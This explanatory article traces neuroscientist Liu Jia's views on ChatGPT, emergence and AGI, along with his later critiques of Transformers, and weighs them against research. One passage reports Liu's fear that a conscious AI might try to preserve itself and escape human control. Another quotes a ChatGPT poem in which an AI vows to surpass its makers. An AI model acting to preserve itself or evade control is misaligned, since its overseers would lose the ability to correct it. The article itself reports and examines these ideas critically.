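# Liu Jia on ChatGPT and how close artificial general intelligence is

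## Who is Liu Jia, and what did he think of AI before ChatGPT?

Liu Jia (刘嘉) is a Chinese cognitive neuroscientist who studies how brain activity produces perception, memory and thought. He heads the Department of Psychology and Cognitive Sciences at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is a chief scientist at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that also runs a large AI conference. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Liu has often spoken publicly about whether systems like it lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. His answers have shifted over the years, partly because he came to AI from laboratory research on how people recognise faces.

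### Career

Liu studied psychology at Peking University from 1990 to 1997, according to his Chinese-language CV, Tsinghua University's *刘嘉*. He earned a bachelor's and then a master's degree there, with a minor in electronics and information systems. He then did a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Nancy Kanwisher, who studies the patches of human visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. His 2002 thesis was on the neural mechanisms of face recognition. He was briefly a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then became a professor at Beijing Normal University in 2005 and moved to Tsinghua in 2020. The university's English page, Tsinghua University's *Jia Liu* (2021), instead gives 2003 for the doctorate and 2006 for Beijing Normal. By 2025 he was chair of his department, according to a lecture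 notice, Tsinghua University's *What can psychology and brain science do for AI?* (2025).

Many Chinese television viewers know his work from *The Brain* (最强大脑), a contest in which people perform feats of memory and recognition. He was chief scientific adviser for its first six seasons.

The fullest account of his changing opinions is a 2026 profile in China Newsweek, *大学要么凋亡，要么变革，清华顶流教授这样说*. He told the reporter that people often ask him why a psychologist is working on AI. He thinks they ask because people in China tend to equate psychology with counselling, which makes up only a small part of the research. The profile also gives some precedents for his work. A neuroscientist and a logician designed the first artificial neuron, and a psychologist built the perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

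### Neural networks, language models and general intelligence

Liu remarked in the same profile that when people talk about AI today, they are really talking about artificial neural networks. These networks consist of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. To train a network, engineers feed in examples, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a very large number of times. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns a rule that nobody wrote down, and that rule is spread across its weights. This is why researchers, including Liu, call networks "black boxes".

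A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Most use a design called the Transformer, which lets the network draw on all the earlier text in a passage and give more weight to the parts that matter for the prediction. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, name three techniques behind ChatGPT. The first is pre-training, the long stage of text prediction. The second is in-context learning, the finished model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the user's message without changing its weights. The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which comes after pre-training. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring replies. According to *人工智能大模型* (2023),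 an essay on large models as a historical event, OpenAI added this third technique to its earlier model GPT-3 to make ChatGPT.

Kanaya and Magine (2024) write in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* that AI research originally aimed for AGI, a single technology that could handle many tasks much as humans do. They say that until recently, engineers built systems for narrowly defined tasks, and those systems failed on even slight variations. The networks Liu worked with before ChatGPT were all narrow in this sense. They processed pictures, and most of what he believed about AI before late 2022 came from experiments with faces.

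### The face networks

In the China Newsweek reporter's summary, Liu thought around 2002 that AI would not surpass humans. That view was easy to hold then, since even the best machines recognised faces poorly, and Liu was studying human vision with brain scans, genetics and perceptual tests.

Deep neural networks, which have many layers, took off in 2012, and Liu's research began to extend into AI. His team trained a network to tell the sex of a face, with accuracy reaching 100 per cent. According to the profile, he was more surprised that the network showed the same psychological phenomena as people. In the reporter's paraphrase, he realised at that moment that a new silicon-based species had been born. Liu is then quoted directly as saying that human civilisation had so far evolved step by step, and that AI might bring a leap and become a "singularity", a point after which the old pace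 of change no longer applies.

The profile does not identify the network or the phenomena. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021), with Liu as senior author, is the most likely match. If so, the moment came well after 2012, because the team built on VGG-Face, a network that other researchers published in 2015, and first posted their results in June 2020.

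VGG-Face had already learned to identify 2,662 individuals from more than two million photographs. Song and colleagues replaced its final layer with two units, one for male and one for female, and trained only the connections into that layer, on 21,458 photographs of 52 people. The modified network was 100 per cent correct on those photographs and on other photographs of the same people. In a fairer test, on 24 people new to the network, it was 98.6 per cent correct.

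The team compared the cues that the network and people relied on, because a network can score high without working the way a person does. They took an average face halfway between male and female and covered it with random visual noise. Some noise patterns make the face look slightly more male, others slightly more female. The network classified 20,000 of these noisy faces, and 16 students classified 1,000 each. For the network and the students separately, the researchers subtracted the average noise in the "male" trials from the average noise in the "female" trials. The result is a picture of the features that influenced the decision.

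The picture from the network and the picture from the students correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of the agreement was in the coarse structure of the face. The correlation was 0.87 for the broadest patterns of light and dark and 0.11 for the finest detail.

The team then repeated the procedure with AlexNet, a network trained to sort pictures into 1,000 kinds of object. Its training pictures included many faces, but it never had to tell one person from another. It learned to classify sex with 89.3 per cent accuracy, but its cues were almost uncorrelated with the students' (−0.04). A third network, with the same layout as VGG-Face but trained on objects, also differed widely from people. So VGG-Face's resemblance to people came from having learned to recognise individuals, as people do, and neither the task of classifying sex nor the network's design was enough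 to produce it.

### A network that had never seen a face

A second experiment from Liu's group gives a better idea of what a "psychological phenomenon" in a network might be. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took up the old question of whether the brain's face regions are innate or built by experience. Researchers can't raise a child who never sees faces to find out. They can use a network instead, because it starts with no genes for face recognition and they control all of its experience.

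The team started from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs. Software searched for faces, and two people then checked the remaining pictures and removed any that showed a human or monkey face, including faces in cartoons and artworks. That left 662,619 photographs in 736 categories. The researchers trained a new copy of AlexNet on these and compared it with the ordinary AlexNet.

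To test the two networks, they added a new output stage to each and trained it on labelled faces, so the "deprivation" applied only to the layers that analyse the image. The deprived network distinguished faces from other objects with 86.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.9 per cent for the ordinary one. It was slightly better at telling 133 individuals apart, with 69.3 per cent accuracy against 65.9 per cent, where guessing would give less than 1 per cent.

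AlexNet analyses an image through sets of filters called channels. Xu and colleagues also searched its last filtering layer for channels that responded more to faces than to any other category. The ordinary network had four such channels, and the deprived network had two, although it had never needed to detect a face. Five further deprived copies had one or two each. The deprived networks' channels were much less specialised, responding on average 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network.

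The psychological phenomenon is the face inversion effect, in which people recognise faces much better upright than upside down. Their brains also respond more strongly to upright faces, and psychologists take this as a sign that we process a face as a whole rather than feature by feature. The ordinary AlexNet's face channels showed the same preference for upright faces, although nobody had designed them to. The deprived network did not show it. Xu and colleagues concluded that a rough face detector can develop from general visual experience, without a genetic head start, and that experience of faces then makes it more human-like.

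The title of their paper refers to a module that "emerged". Liu later emphasized emergence in a different sense, in which large systems gain abilities that smaller versions lack. Size was not a factor in the paper's result, since both networks had essentially the same design.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to brains. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques raised for a year by researchers who wore masks, so that the animals saw hands and bodies but no faces. Scans afterwards found no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed as usual. Xu and colleagues knew of this work and stressed that such animals still show weak and variable responses to faces and, in another study, could tell faces apart. The channels themselves also have a rival explanation. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in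 networks with no training, and found that training on pictures with few faces made those units less selective. If that holds generally, some of the "module" comes from the network's wiring, before any experience.

Liu's group found fairly specific resemblances between people and networks, which depended heavily on what the networks had learned beforehand. Song and colleagues cautioned that face perception is a very specialised skill, so other abilities would need their own tests. These resemblances don't show that the networks are a new species or form of life, a conclusion Liu drew himself in conversation with a journalist.

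### The brain as a source of designs

His research programme from these years was more sober. According to Tsinghua University's page on his laboratory, neuroscientists already have tools for studying a system whose workings they cannot read directly, such as single-cell recordings, brain imaging and the study of damage. Liu proposed using these tools on artificial networks. Removing every face from a network's training data fits this plan well. The Beijing academy conference's notice of a June 2020 forum, *与6位图灵奖得主和100多位专家共同探讨人工智能的下一个十年* (2020), contains almost the same text, so the idea was circulating more than two years before ChatGPT.

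Brain science and AI were meant to inform each other. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution has shaped nervous systems to process information, and the programme text in Tsinghua University's *AI of Brain & Cognition Center* (2022), dated January, presents them as a source of designs for the next generation of AI. Researchers can also vary a network's structure and surroundings to "re-run" evolution, as Tsinghua University's summary of the programme puts it, and find out what gave rise to the human mind. *Cognitive NeuroIntelligence* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an editorial that Liu co-wrote, gave the combined field its name.

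Liu had held since at least January 2022, before his enthusiasm for ChatGPT, that biology should supply the designs for neural networks. By 2026 he was building a digital model of a mouse brain and looking to biology for better network designs, which can look like a reversal to readers who know only about his enthusiasm for language models.

### June 2022

Five months after that text, at the Beijing academy's conference in June 2022, Liu still maintained that humans were the highest intelligence in the world, China Newsweek reports. The three-day online conference opened on 31 May, according to Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022), so he would have spoken on 1 or 2 June. The magazine's account is thin evidence for his exact position, because it was written four years later and paraphrases him in a single sentence.

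The profile describes his views on AI as having gone back and forth. His June remark is compatible with the idea of a silicon species, though the two seem at odds, because a new kind of intelligence can exist and still be inferior to ours. The remark was also only about which intelligence ranked highest in 2022, so it left open whether AI could overtake people later. His 2002 view was stronger because it ruled that out. Judging by the magazine's evidence, he had probably given up that view before ChatGPT existed, once he had begun to talk of a leap in civilisation.

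According to the profile, Liu had changed his conclusion by November and now saw the joining of brain and AI as the new direction of human evolution. The magazine treats ChatGPT as the turning point in his thinking, but OpenAI released it on the last day of that month. Either Liu had started to change his mind before he could have used ChatGPT, or the magazine uses "November" loosely to include the weeks that followed.

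## Why did he call ChatGPT the spark of general intelligence?

Liu explained his view of ChatGPT in late September 2023, when Niu Fulian (牛福莲) and Wang Qiang (王强) of the Tencent Research Institute, the think tank of a large Chinese technology company, visited him at Tsinghua. Their interview is now available as a repost on the website Coinlive. He told them that ChatGPT had not reached AGI but had lit the spark for it. He explained that a spark can start a prairie fire and can also give hope in the dark. He thought that with the spark lit, the remaining work was only engineering.

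Microsoft researchers had already used the image in the title of their March 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper was about GPT-4, the model that followed the original ChatGPT. Liu connected the word "spark" to a much longer history.

### A second cognitive revolution

Liu dates the first cognitive revolution to 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* shared the earth with the stronger Neanderthals. Until then, stone tools had become finer but had not changed much in kind. Then people began to make necklaces and to carve patterns into stone and bone. Liu attributes this to a new way of thinking in rules of the form "if … and … then". If an object has a hole, and someone passes a string through it, then it can hang with others on a necklace. People could use the same kind of rule to make a sail from cloth and sticks. He says this way of thinking grew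 into deductive reasoning and let our ancestors displace the Neanderthals.

The idea comes from the British psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who calls the ability the "systemizing mechanism". Liu's group had used it a few months earlier in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which opens with an ancient man threading shells into a necklace and cites Baron-Cohen for the mental skill this takes. Archaeologists disagree about whether there was a sudden revolution. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa over a much longer time.

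Liu told Niu and Wang that people propose other candidates for the second revolution, such as the atomic bomb. He accepts only AGI, because it would create a new intelligent species by a route unlike 3.5 billion years of biological evolution. The first revolution made *Homo sapiens* master of the planet, and the second might add another intelligence alongside it. Liu had already spoken of a "silicon-based species" when his face network behaved like people, and he now made that idea part of a theory of history.

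This is why he thought the comparison with the iPhone understated ChatGPT's importance. The phrase "AI's iPhone moment" comes from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whom Hu Lin (胡琳, 2025) quotes in lecture slides at Sichuan University. Liu thought it reflected a businessman's way of judging the technology. He said electricity and the steam engine might matter little compared with AGI, because AI could carry on civilisation after humans. He compared civilisation to a person and the species that carries it to a car, which nobody mourns when it breaks down and a better one replaces it.

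Others who welcomed ChatGPT were more restrained. An undated text from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, *大模型及其发展趋势*, also credits ChatGPT with lighting the way to AGI, but compares large models to an operating system such as Windows and puts AGI perhaps ten or twenty years off. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* (2023), Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, called ChatGPT "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress and complained that it lacked the core of cognition.

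### Bigger brains, bigger models

Liu compared the development of AI to the evolution of the human brain to explain why he thought ChatGPT was on the right track. Evolution had no clear direction for billions of years, he said, until our ancestors began to walk upright. After that, every small increase in brain size brought a large advantage, and the brain tripled in size in three million years. AI researchers had likewise tried one method after another. OpenAI then focused on making models larger, and the Transformer made large models efficient. In his view, researchers had found their direction, so progress would now speed up.

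Liu says a big brain was an advantage mostly because it helped people imitate others. When one person discovers how to make fire, the discovery helps the tribe only if others can learn it, and people with larger brains learn more easily. They also find mates more easily and pass on their genes. Liu concluded that imitation created humanity, "not labour", contradicting a line by Friedrich Engels that Chinese readers know from school.

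He said that a small model can do almost nothing, but that new abilities emerge as models get larger. He even said the essence of intelligence might come down to one word, "big".

He then qualified this, saying that size is necessary but not sufficient. Coaches pick tall basketball players, but height alone doesn't make anyone good at the game. Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, but that doesn't guarantee intelligence. Knowledge matters too. He said a newborn sent back 5,000 years would be no cleverer than the people there, because the brain hasn't changed, but a modern adult would become their spiritual leader. A huge model is likewise useless without enough good text, so ChatGPT wasn't possible before the internet, and if OpenAI hadn't built it, another company would have.

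### Does brain size explain intelligence?

*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* supports the tripling, reporting that the human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. China Newsweek reports a stronger version of Liu's argument, in which the brain passed a critical size and set off the cognitive explosion of 70,000 to 100,000 years ago. But *Homo sapiens* skulls from about 300,000 years ago, long before that explosion, already held brains of modern size, and Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. Liu's own point about accumulated knowledge explains the delay better than a size threshold does.

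Comparisons between living animals also cause problems, even for the modest claim that size is necessary. New Caledonian crows, whose brains weigh less than ten grams, make tools. A sperm whale's brain weighs up to 8 kg and ours about 1.3 kg, according to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*. A common solution is to compare an animal's brain with what is normal for its body size. By that measure, the human brain is up to seven times larger than expected, and some dolphins' brains are up to four times larger. This does little for Liu's analogy, because a language model has no body.

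Counting neurons looks more promising. A giraffe's cortex, the brain's outer layer, weighs about as much as a gorilla's, but the gorilla's has five times as many neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. Elephants fit the pattern too. Their brains are about three times the size of ours and have three times as many neurons (257 billion), but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* puts 97.5 per cent of these in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human figure. *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates that great apes have 8 or 9 billion.

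*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. If the number of cortical neurons alone determined intelligence, pilot whales should be more intelligent than humans.

Among humans, the link between brain size and intelligence is real but weak. Liu spoke of many studies showing that people with larger brains are better imitators. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means that volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. How a brain's neurons are arranged and what a person has learned seem to matter much more. Liu later took up the question of arrangement himself, when he turned away from ever-larger Transformers.

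### Do abilities really emerge in language models?

The other half of the analogy was also disputed, in 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues had collected examples in 2022 of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance but models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called such abilities emergent.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task calls for a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the model succeeds with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate shoots up from 3 per cent to 17 to 59. They found that, on one large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed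 emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

That did not settle the question. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, also at Tsinghua, reported that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. They also found that models with the same prediction error performed alike, whatever their size. A small model trained on more text can therefore match a larger one trained on less. This is consistent with Liu's remark about needing enough good text, but harder to reconcile with the idea that "big" is the essence of intelligence.

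By 2025 part of the argument was about what "emergence" means. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that a jump in test scores is not enough to show it. In physics the term usually means that a system of many parts comes to follow simpler laws at a higher level, such as the laws that describe a gas by its temperature. They also distinguished having many capabilities from being intelligent, which they defined as solving problems with fewer resources.

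Larger models clearly gained abilities, and on either reading of the graphs ChatGPT could do things its small predecessors could not. That is enough to support Liu's description of it as a spark of general intelligence. He also expects a sudden "cognitive explosion" in AI, which would require a real threshold, and the evidence for one is mixed.

### Testing models for emotional intelligence

Liu's group had some data on how a model's size affects its abilities. Wang and colleagues, with Liu as senior author, wrote 40 short stories that end in mixed feelings. In one, a student thinks he did badly in a mathematics competition, then learns he placed in the top ten. The test-taker divides ten points among four emotions, which for this story are surprised, joyful, puzzled and proud.

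The test has no right answers in the usual sense, so the team gave it to 541 students in China and averaged their answers to each story. The closer a person's answers were to those averages, the better their score. The team then scaled the scores like those of an IQ test, so that the average student scored 100 and about two thirds scored between 85 and 115. Three people the team had picked for their high emotional intelligence each did better than at least 73 per cent of the students.

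GPT-4 scored 117, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which the study dates to the day of ChatGPT's release, scored 103. The researchers also checked whether the stories that were hard for people were hard for each model. The last column below gives the correlation for each model; between one student and the rest, it averaged about 0.20.

| Model | Parameters | Score | Students it outscored | Match with human pattern |
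|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not public | 117 | 89% | 0.28 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 114 | 83% | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 175 billion | 103 | 52% | 0.04 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 102 | 50% | 0.11 |
| Babbage | 3 billion | 100 | 44% | −0.12 |
| DaVinci | 175 billion | 87 | 18% | 0.41 |
| Koala | 13 billion | 83 | 13% | 0.43 |

The ranking in this table doesn't follow model size. Babbage scored higher than DaVinci with a sixtieth of the parameters, although neither could do the test at all until the researchers added worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. Wang and colleagues thought training mattered more than size, citing the rise in score from text-davinci-002, which outscored 23 per cent of the students, to text-davinci-003, which had the extra training on human feedback. They added that such comparisons can't establish a cause.

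Babbage may also have scored well because the test rewards bland answers. *EQ-Bench* (2023), which introduced a rival test, argues that models as weak as Babbage and Curie should not reach the human average, and that scoring against a crowd's average can introduce bias. Averaging hundreds of answers evens out the scores across emotions. On the two sample stories that Wang and colleagues print, a test-taker who ignored the story and gave every emotion 2.5 points would land 1.69 and 1.12 points from the average, closer than GPT-4's mean distance of 1.89 over the whole test. This strategy may work less well on the other 38 stories.

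Even at face value, the score of 117 covers only one part of emotional intelligence, understanding other people's emotions as described in writing. Wang and colleagues left perceiving, using and managing emotions for later work. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for AI, reports that the models of the time still trailed people on EmoBench, a harder test. The last column is perhaps more useful for thinking about general intelligence. GPT-3.5-turbo did as well as an average student overall but did poorly on quite different stories, so a human-level score on one test is a poor guide to how a model will do on another.

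### The poem

Liu seems to have been moved more by a poem than by test scores. He once asked ChatGPT whether creating AGI was a fatal mistake on humanity's part, and it replied with a poem. China Newsweek prints part of it but gives no date for the exchange. In the poem, an AI tells its makers that they gave it reasoning but no remorse, and that they want it to be a god but doubt that they deserve a god's forgiveness. The poem ends with the AI saying that one day it will understand them through the remorse they refuse to admit, and then "I will forgive you, and surpass you."

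Liu told the magazine that the poem stunned him and had a sense of transcendence he could not have produced himself. It was as if a baby who could not yet string words together had suddenly written a poem.

His surprise at the quality is reasonable, but the poem is weak evidence of what ChatGPT wants or feels. Creations that outgrow and judge their creators are a stock theme of science fiction. Language models are trained on a great deal of science fiction, and Liu all but asked for that theme in his question. Wang and colleagues had themselves written that language models "do not possess internal emotional states or experiences".

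### Would a large enough model be conscious?

In the interview with Niu and Wang, Liu expected that to change as models grew. He considered two possible origins for consciousness. One was that aliens gave it to us, which he dismissed because it doesn't explain how the aliens became conscious. The other was that it arises by itself once a system is large enough, in which case a large enough model will inevitably become conscious. This frightened him because a conscious AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might try to preserve itself and escape human control. He suggested that some of the scientists then calling for a halt to larger models might have foreseen this.

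For support, Liu cited the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, summarising it as the idea that all the neurons firing together produce more information than the sum of what each produces alone. The theory starts roughly there, but it doesn't lead to his conclusion. It measures how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and that measure can stay low however large the system grows. If signals only run one way through the system, the measure is zero.

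The standard example is the cerebellum, which contains most of the human brain's neurons, yet people can lose much of it and remain fully conscious. The theory explains this by the cerebellum's many separate, parallel circuits. It also holds that consciousness depends on the hardware, not on the program running on it. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. On the theory Liu invoked, then, a bigger model on the same kind of chips is no closer to consciousness. He could still be right under another theory, such as one in which consciousness depends on what a system computes, but he would need to argue for that theory.

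Most experts do not think today's chatbots are conscious, while the public tends to think they are, according to surveys that Lin Zuoquan (林作铨, 2025) of Peking University mentions in the essay *人工意识*. Liu's prediction was about future models, so it doesn't contradict those experts.

Liu also co-authored a more cautious commentary, *Promoting interactions between cognitive science and large language models* (Qu, Du and colleagues, 2024), which the journal received on 26 September 2023, within days of the interview. He and his twelve co-authors agree that emergent abilities suggest a path to AGI. But they add that science lacks the theories and tools to assess such emergence, and they treat self-awareness in language models as an open question.

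## What does he say large language models lack compared with the human brain?

By the summer of 2026 Liu was much less enthusiastic about large language models. China Newsweek reports that in recent years he had thought of building one on the Transformer himself, but found that route "wildly wrong" (错得离谱). When the magazine's reporter visited him in July, he wrote down 32 × 56 × 83 and asked how fast the reporter could work it out. He said a calculator would already have finished, then asked whether a calculator, or a lot of calculators, would be intelligent. In the reporter's paraphrase, he thinks current AI is still at the level of solving olympiad problems and is not essentially different from "many calculators".

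### Did he change his mind?

The magazine also writes that Liu has "always believed" that AGI lies in the human mind and not in large models. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Niu and Wang in 2023. He called the rest an engineering problem and said that AGI faced no more obstacles and might arrive, on the timescale of civilisation, in a snap of the fingers.

His 2023 and 2026 positions are partly compatible, because he says that size is necessary but not sufficient. AGI could need a very large network even if a very large Transformer won't be enough. But he gives different accounts of what else AGI needs. In 2023 he named knowledge as the other ingredient, and he also expected researchers to give AI a body so that it could act. In 2026 he says that intelligence needs a particular structure as well as many parameters, and that the biological brain is the model for it. If the Transformer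 has the wrong structure, then researchers had not found their direction in 2023, and the remaining work was more than engineering.

So he seems to have changed his mind, though partly back to the view he held in January 2022, that biology should supply the designs. A lecture in March 2025 falls between the two positions. Its abstract, on Tsinghua University's website, lists Transformers among technologies "deeply inspired by brain and cognitive mechanisms". It also predicts that future AI based on precise models of neurons will reason more efficiently.

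The calculator comparison proves little by itself, since a single neuron isn't intelligent either and Liu himself had argued for emergence in 2023. The important factors are how the parts are built and how they are connected, and he has made specific criticisms of both.

### Are artificial neurons too simple?

Liu made those criticisms on a podcast, and *The Limitations of Current AI*, a blog post by a listener (Jin, 2026), reports them in the listener's words. The post doesn't name or date the podcast, but it was published on 2 April 2026, so Liu spoke on or before that day.

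A biological neuron has branches spread out in space, and its activity unfolds over time, unlike the simple units of an artificial network. According to Jin, Liu says that one biological neuron has the computing power of five to eight layers of a deep neural network.

The figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They used a detailed computer simulation of how voltage spreads along the branches of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed random signals into its synapses and recorded when the cell fired, to the millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks of various sizes to predict the firing from the same signals. Accurate predictions required five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly when nearby inputs have already raised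 the voltage. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The figure measures how deep one type of network must be to imitate one simulated cell, which is different from the cell's computing power. Predicting exactly how a leaf falls would also take a lot of computation, even though the leaf isn't solving a problem. The figure also depends on the kind of network used. Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, where earlier networks had needed millions, by using a unit with slowly fading memories built in. That result makes the neuron look simpler, but it supports Liu's complaint that artificial neurons leave out time.

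Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggested thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks. But the cell in the study was one of the brain's more elaborate ones. Most human neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which typically have about four short branches.

Engineers can make up for units simpler than biological neurons by using more of them, which is how the imitation worked in the first place, but this is less efficient. In *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, Zhao Guangli (赵广立, 2026) describes a team led by Li Guoqi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that gives the units of a language model richer behaviour over time. The team trained models of 7 and 76 billion parameters and reports efficiency gains of an order of magnitude on very long texts. These gains are a good reason to pursue Liu's idea, but they don't show that a model needs complex units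 to become generally intelligent.

### Does a Transformer lack feedback?

A feedback connection carries signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Jin reports Liu's claim that about 40 per cent of the brain's connections are long-range feedback links, such as those from the frontal lobe to the visual cortex. They help the brain resolve uncertainty and form hypotheses. Liu argues that a trained Transformer has no feedback links and that this limits how well it can reason.

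The 40 per cent figure looks much too high, at least if it refers to individual connections. Nikola Markov and colleagues (2011) traced the neurons that send signals into eight areas of macaque cortex. About 80 per cent were in the same area and 15 per cent in neighbouring areas. Only 3 per cent were in distant areas of cortex, and that 3 per cent includes connections in both directions.

A small share of connections can still matter a great deal. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues compared monkeys with feedforward networks, in which signals run only one way. For pictures that the monkeys recognised and the networks got wrong, the correct answer emerged in the monkeys' visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later than usual. The team took the delay as a sign that signals were circulating, though some may have circulated over short distances.

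Liu is right that while a Transformer computes one token, or piece of text, signals pass only from the first layer to the last. But the model adds each token to its input before computing the next one, so some information from the last layer does reach the first, though very little. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

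Narrow as it is, this channel makes a large difference. A Transformer that has to answer at once has a fixed number of layers to work with, and some simple problems are beyond it, such as finding out whether a path connects two points in a large network. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that writing out intermediate steps extends what a Transformer can compute. With enough steps, the idealised Transformer in their proof can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The ceiling Liu describes is therefore real for a single pass, but it does not apply to a model that can write down its reasoning. (The proof says nothing about whether training will find the right steps.)

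Engineers can also feed more information back into a model. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) had a small language model feed its internal state back in directly, without turning it into words. On a logic task that requires searching among possible routes, it scored 97 per cent, against 78 per cent for the same model reasoning in words. On school mathematics it scored lower, at 34 per cent against 43. So more feedback helps with some kinds of reasoning, roughly as Liu would predict, but the researchers added it to a Transformer without replacing the design.

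### Is a Transformer unable to work in parallel?

Liu's other structural objection, as Jin summarises it, is that next-token prediction is inherently sequential. A person who sees something flying at them takes in the whole scene and dodges, without analysing it token by token. The summary calls this kind of perception "architecturally impossible" for Transformers.

This is mistaken, because a Transformer processes all the tokens of its input at the same time and is sequential only when it generates text. Li Guoqi draws the same distinction in Zhao's article between the massive parallel computation of training and the word-by-word loop of a model in use. Transformers built for vision cut a picture into patches and process them all together. The output doesn't have to come one piece at a time either. π0, a 2024 Transformer-based robot-control model, produces 50 successive movement commands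 at once.

His two complaints are also hard to address together. Before the Transformer, many language systems were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from each word to the next and so have the kind of feedback he wants. But they had to process text one word at a time, which made training slow. The inventors of the Transformer dropped that feedback in 2017, largely to gain parallel processing. The brain has both, and a design that combined them efficiently would be an advance. Liu's example supports only a point about speed, since a very large model may take too long to answer when something is flying at a robot's head.

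### Perception, movement and the cerebellum

Liu argues more broadly that AI has mastered the wrong half of intelligence. Jin summarizes this in terms the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular, with "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking and "System 1" for fast, effortless responses. Current AI handles reasoning, language and mathematics, which Liu assigns to the cerebral cortex. It "has not touched" intuition, perception and movement, which he assigns to the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

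His example is that people grip a full cup harder than an empty one without thinking about it. He says they can do this because the cerebellum holds an intuitive model of the physical world. Neuroscientists have good evidence for something like this. Signals from the hand reach the brain too slowly to guide a fast movement, so the brain has to predict what the movement will do. People with a damaged cerebellum often grip too hard and adjust their grip at the wrong moment.

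Liu also cites the number of neurons, reportedly saying that the cerebellum has about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion, or six to seven times as many as the cortex. The first two figures are about right, but the ratio is too high. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex, a ratio of about four.

The number of these neurons is a poor measure of how hard movement is, because most of them are simple granule cells. Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who was born without a cerebellum. She could walk and speak, though her walk was unsteady and her speech slurred. Other parts of her brain had evidently taken over much of the cerebellum's work.

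The division between the two systems is also too neat, especially for perception. The face regions that Liu studied for his doctorate are in the cerebral cortex, and his group's networks recognised faces at a glance. AI has also made some progress with fast movement. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced an AI-controlled drone against three human champions. The drone steered by its onboard camera and motion sensors, and it won 15 of 25 races. However, the races were all on one known track, while a robot in a kitchen faces a different problem every time.

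Liu told the podcast that existing robots are essentially pre-programmed industrial arms in a new shape. That claim was already out of date. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes a system from Yilun Du's group at Harvard that generates a video of a robot's movement before the robot makes it. Given an instruction, a robot gripper picks up a screwdriver and puts it on a case without anyone programming the movement.

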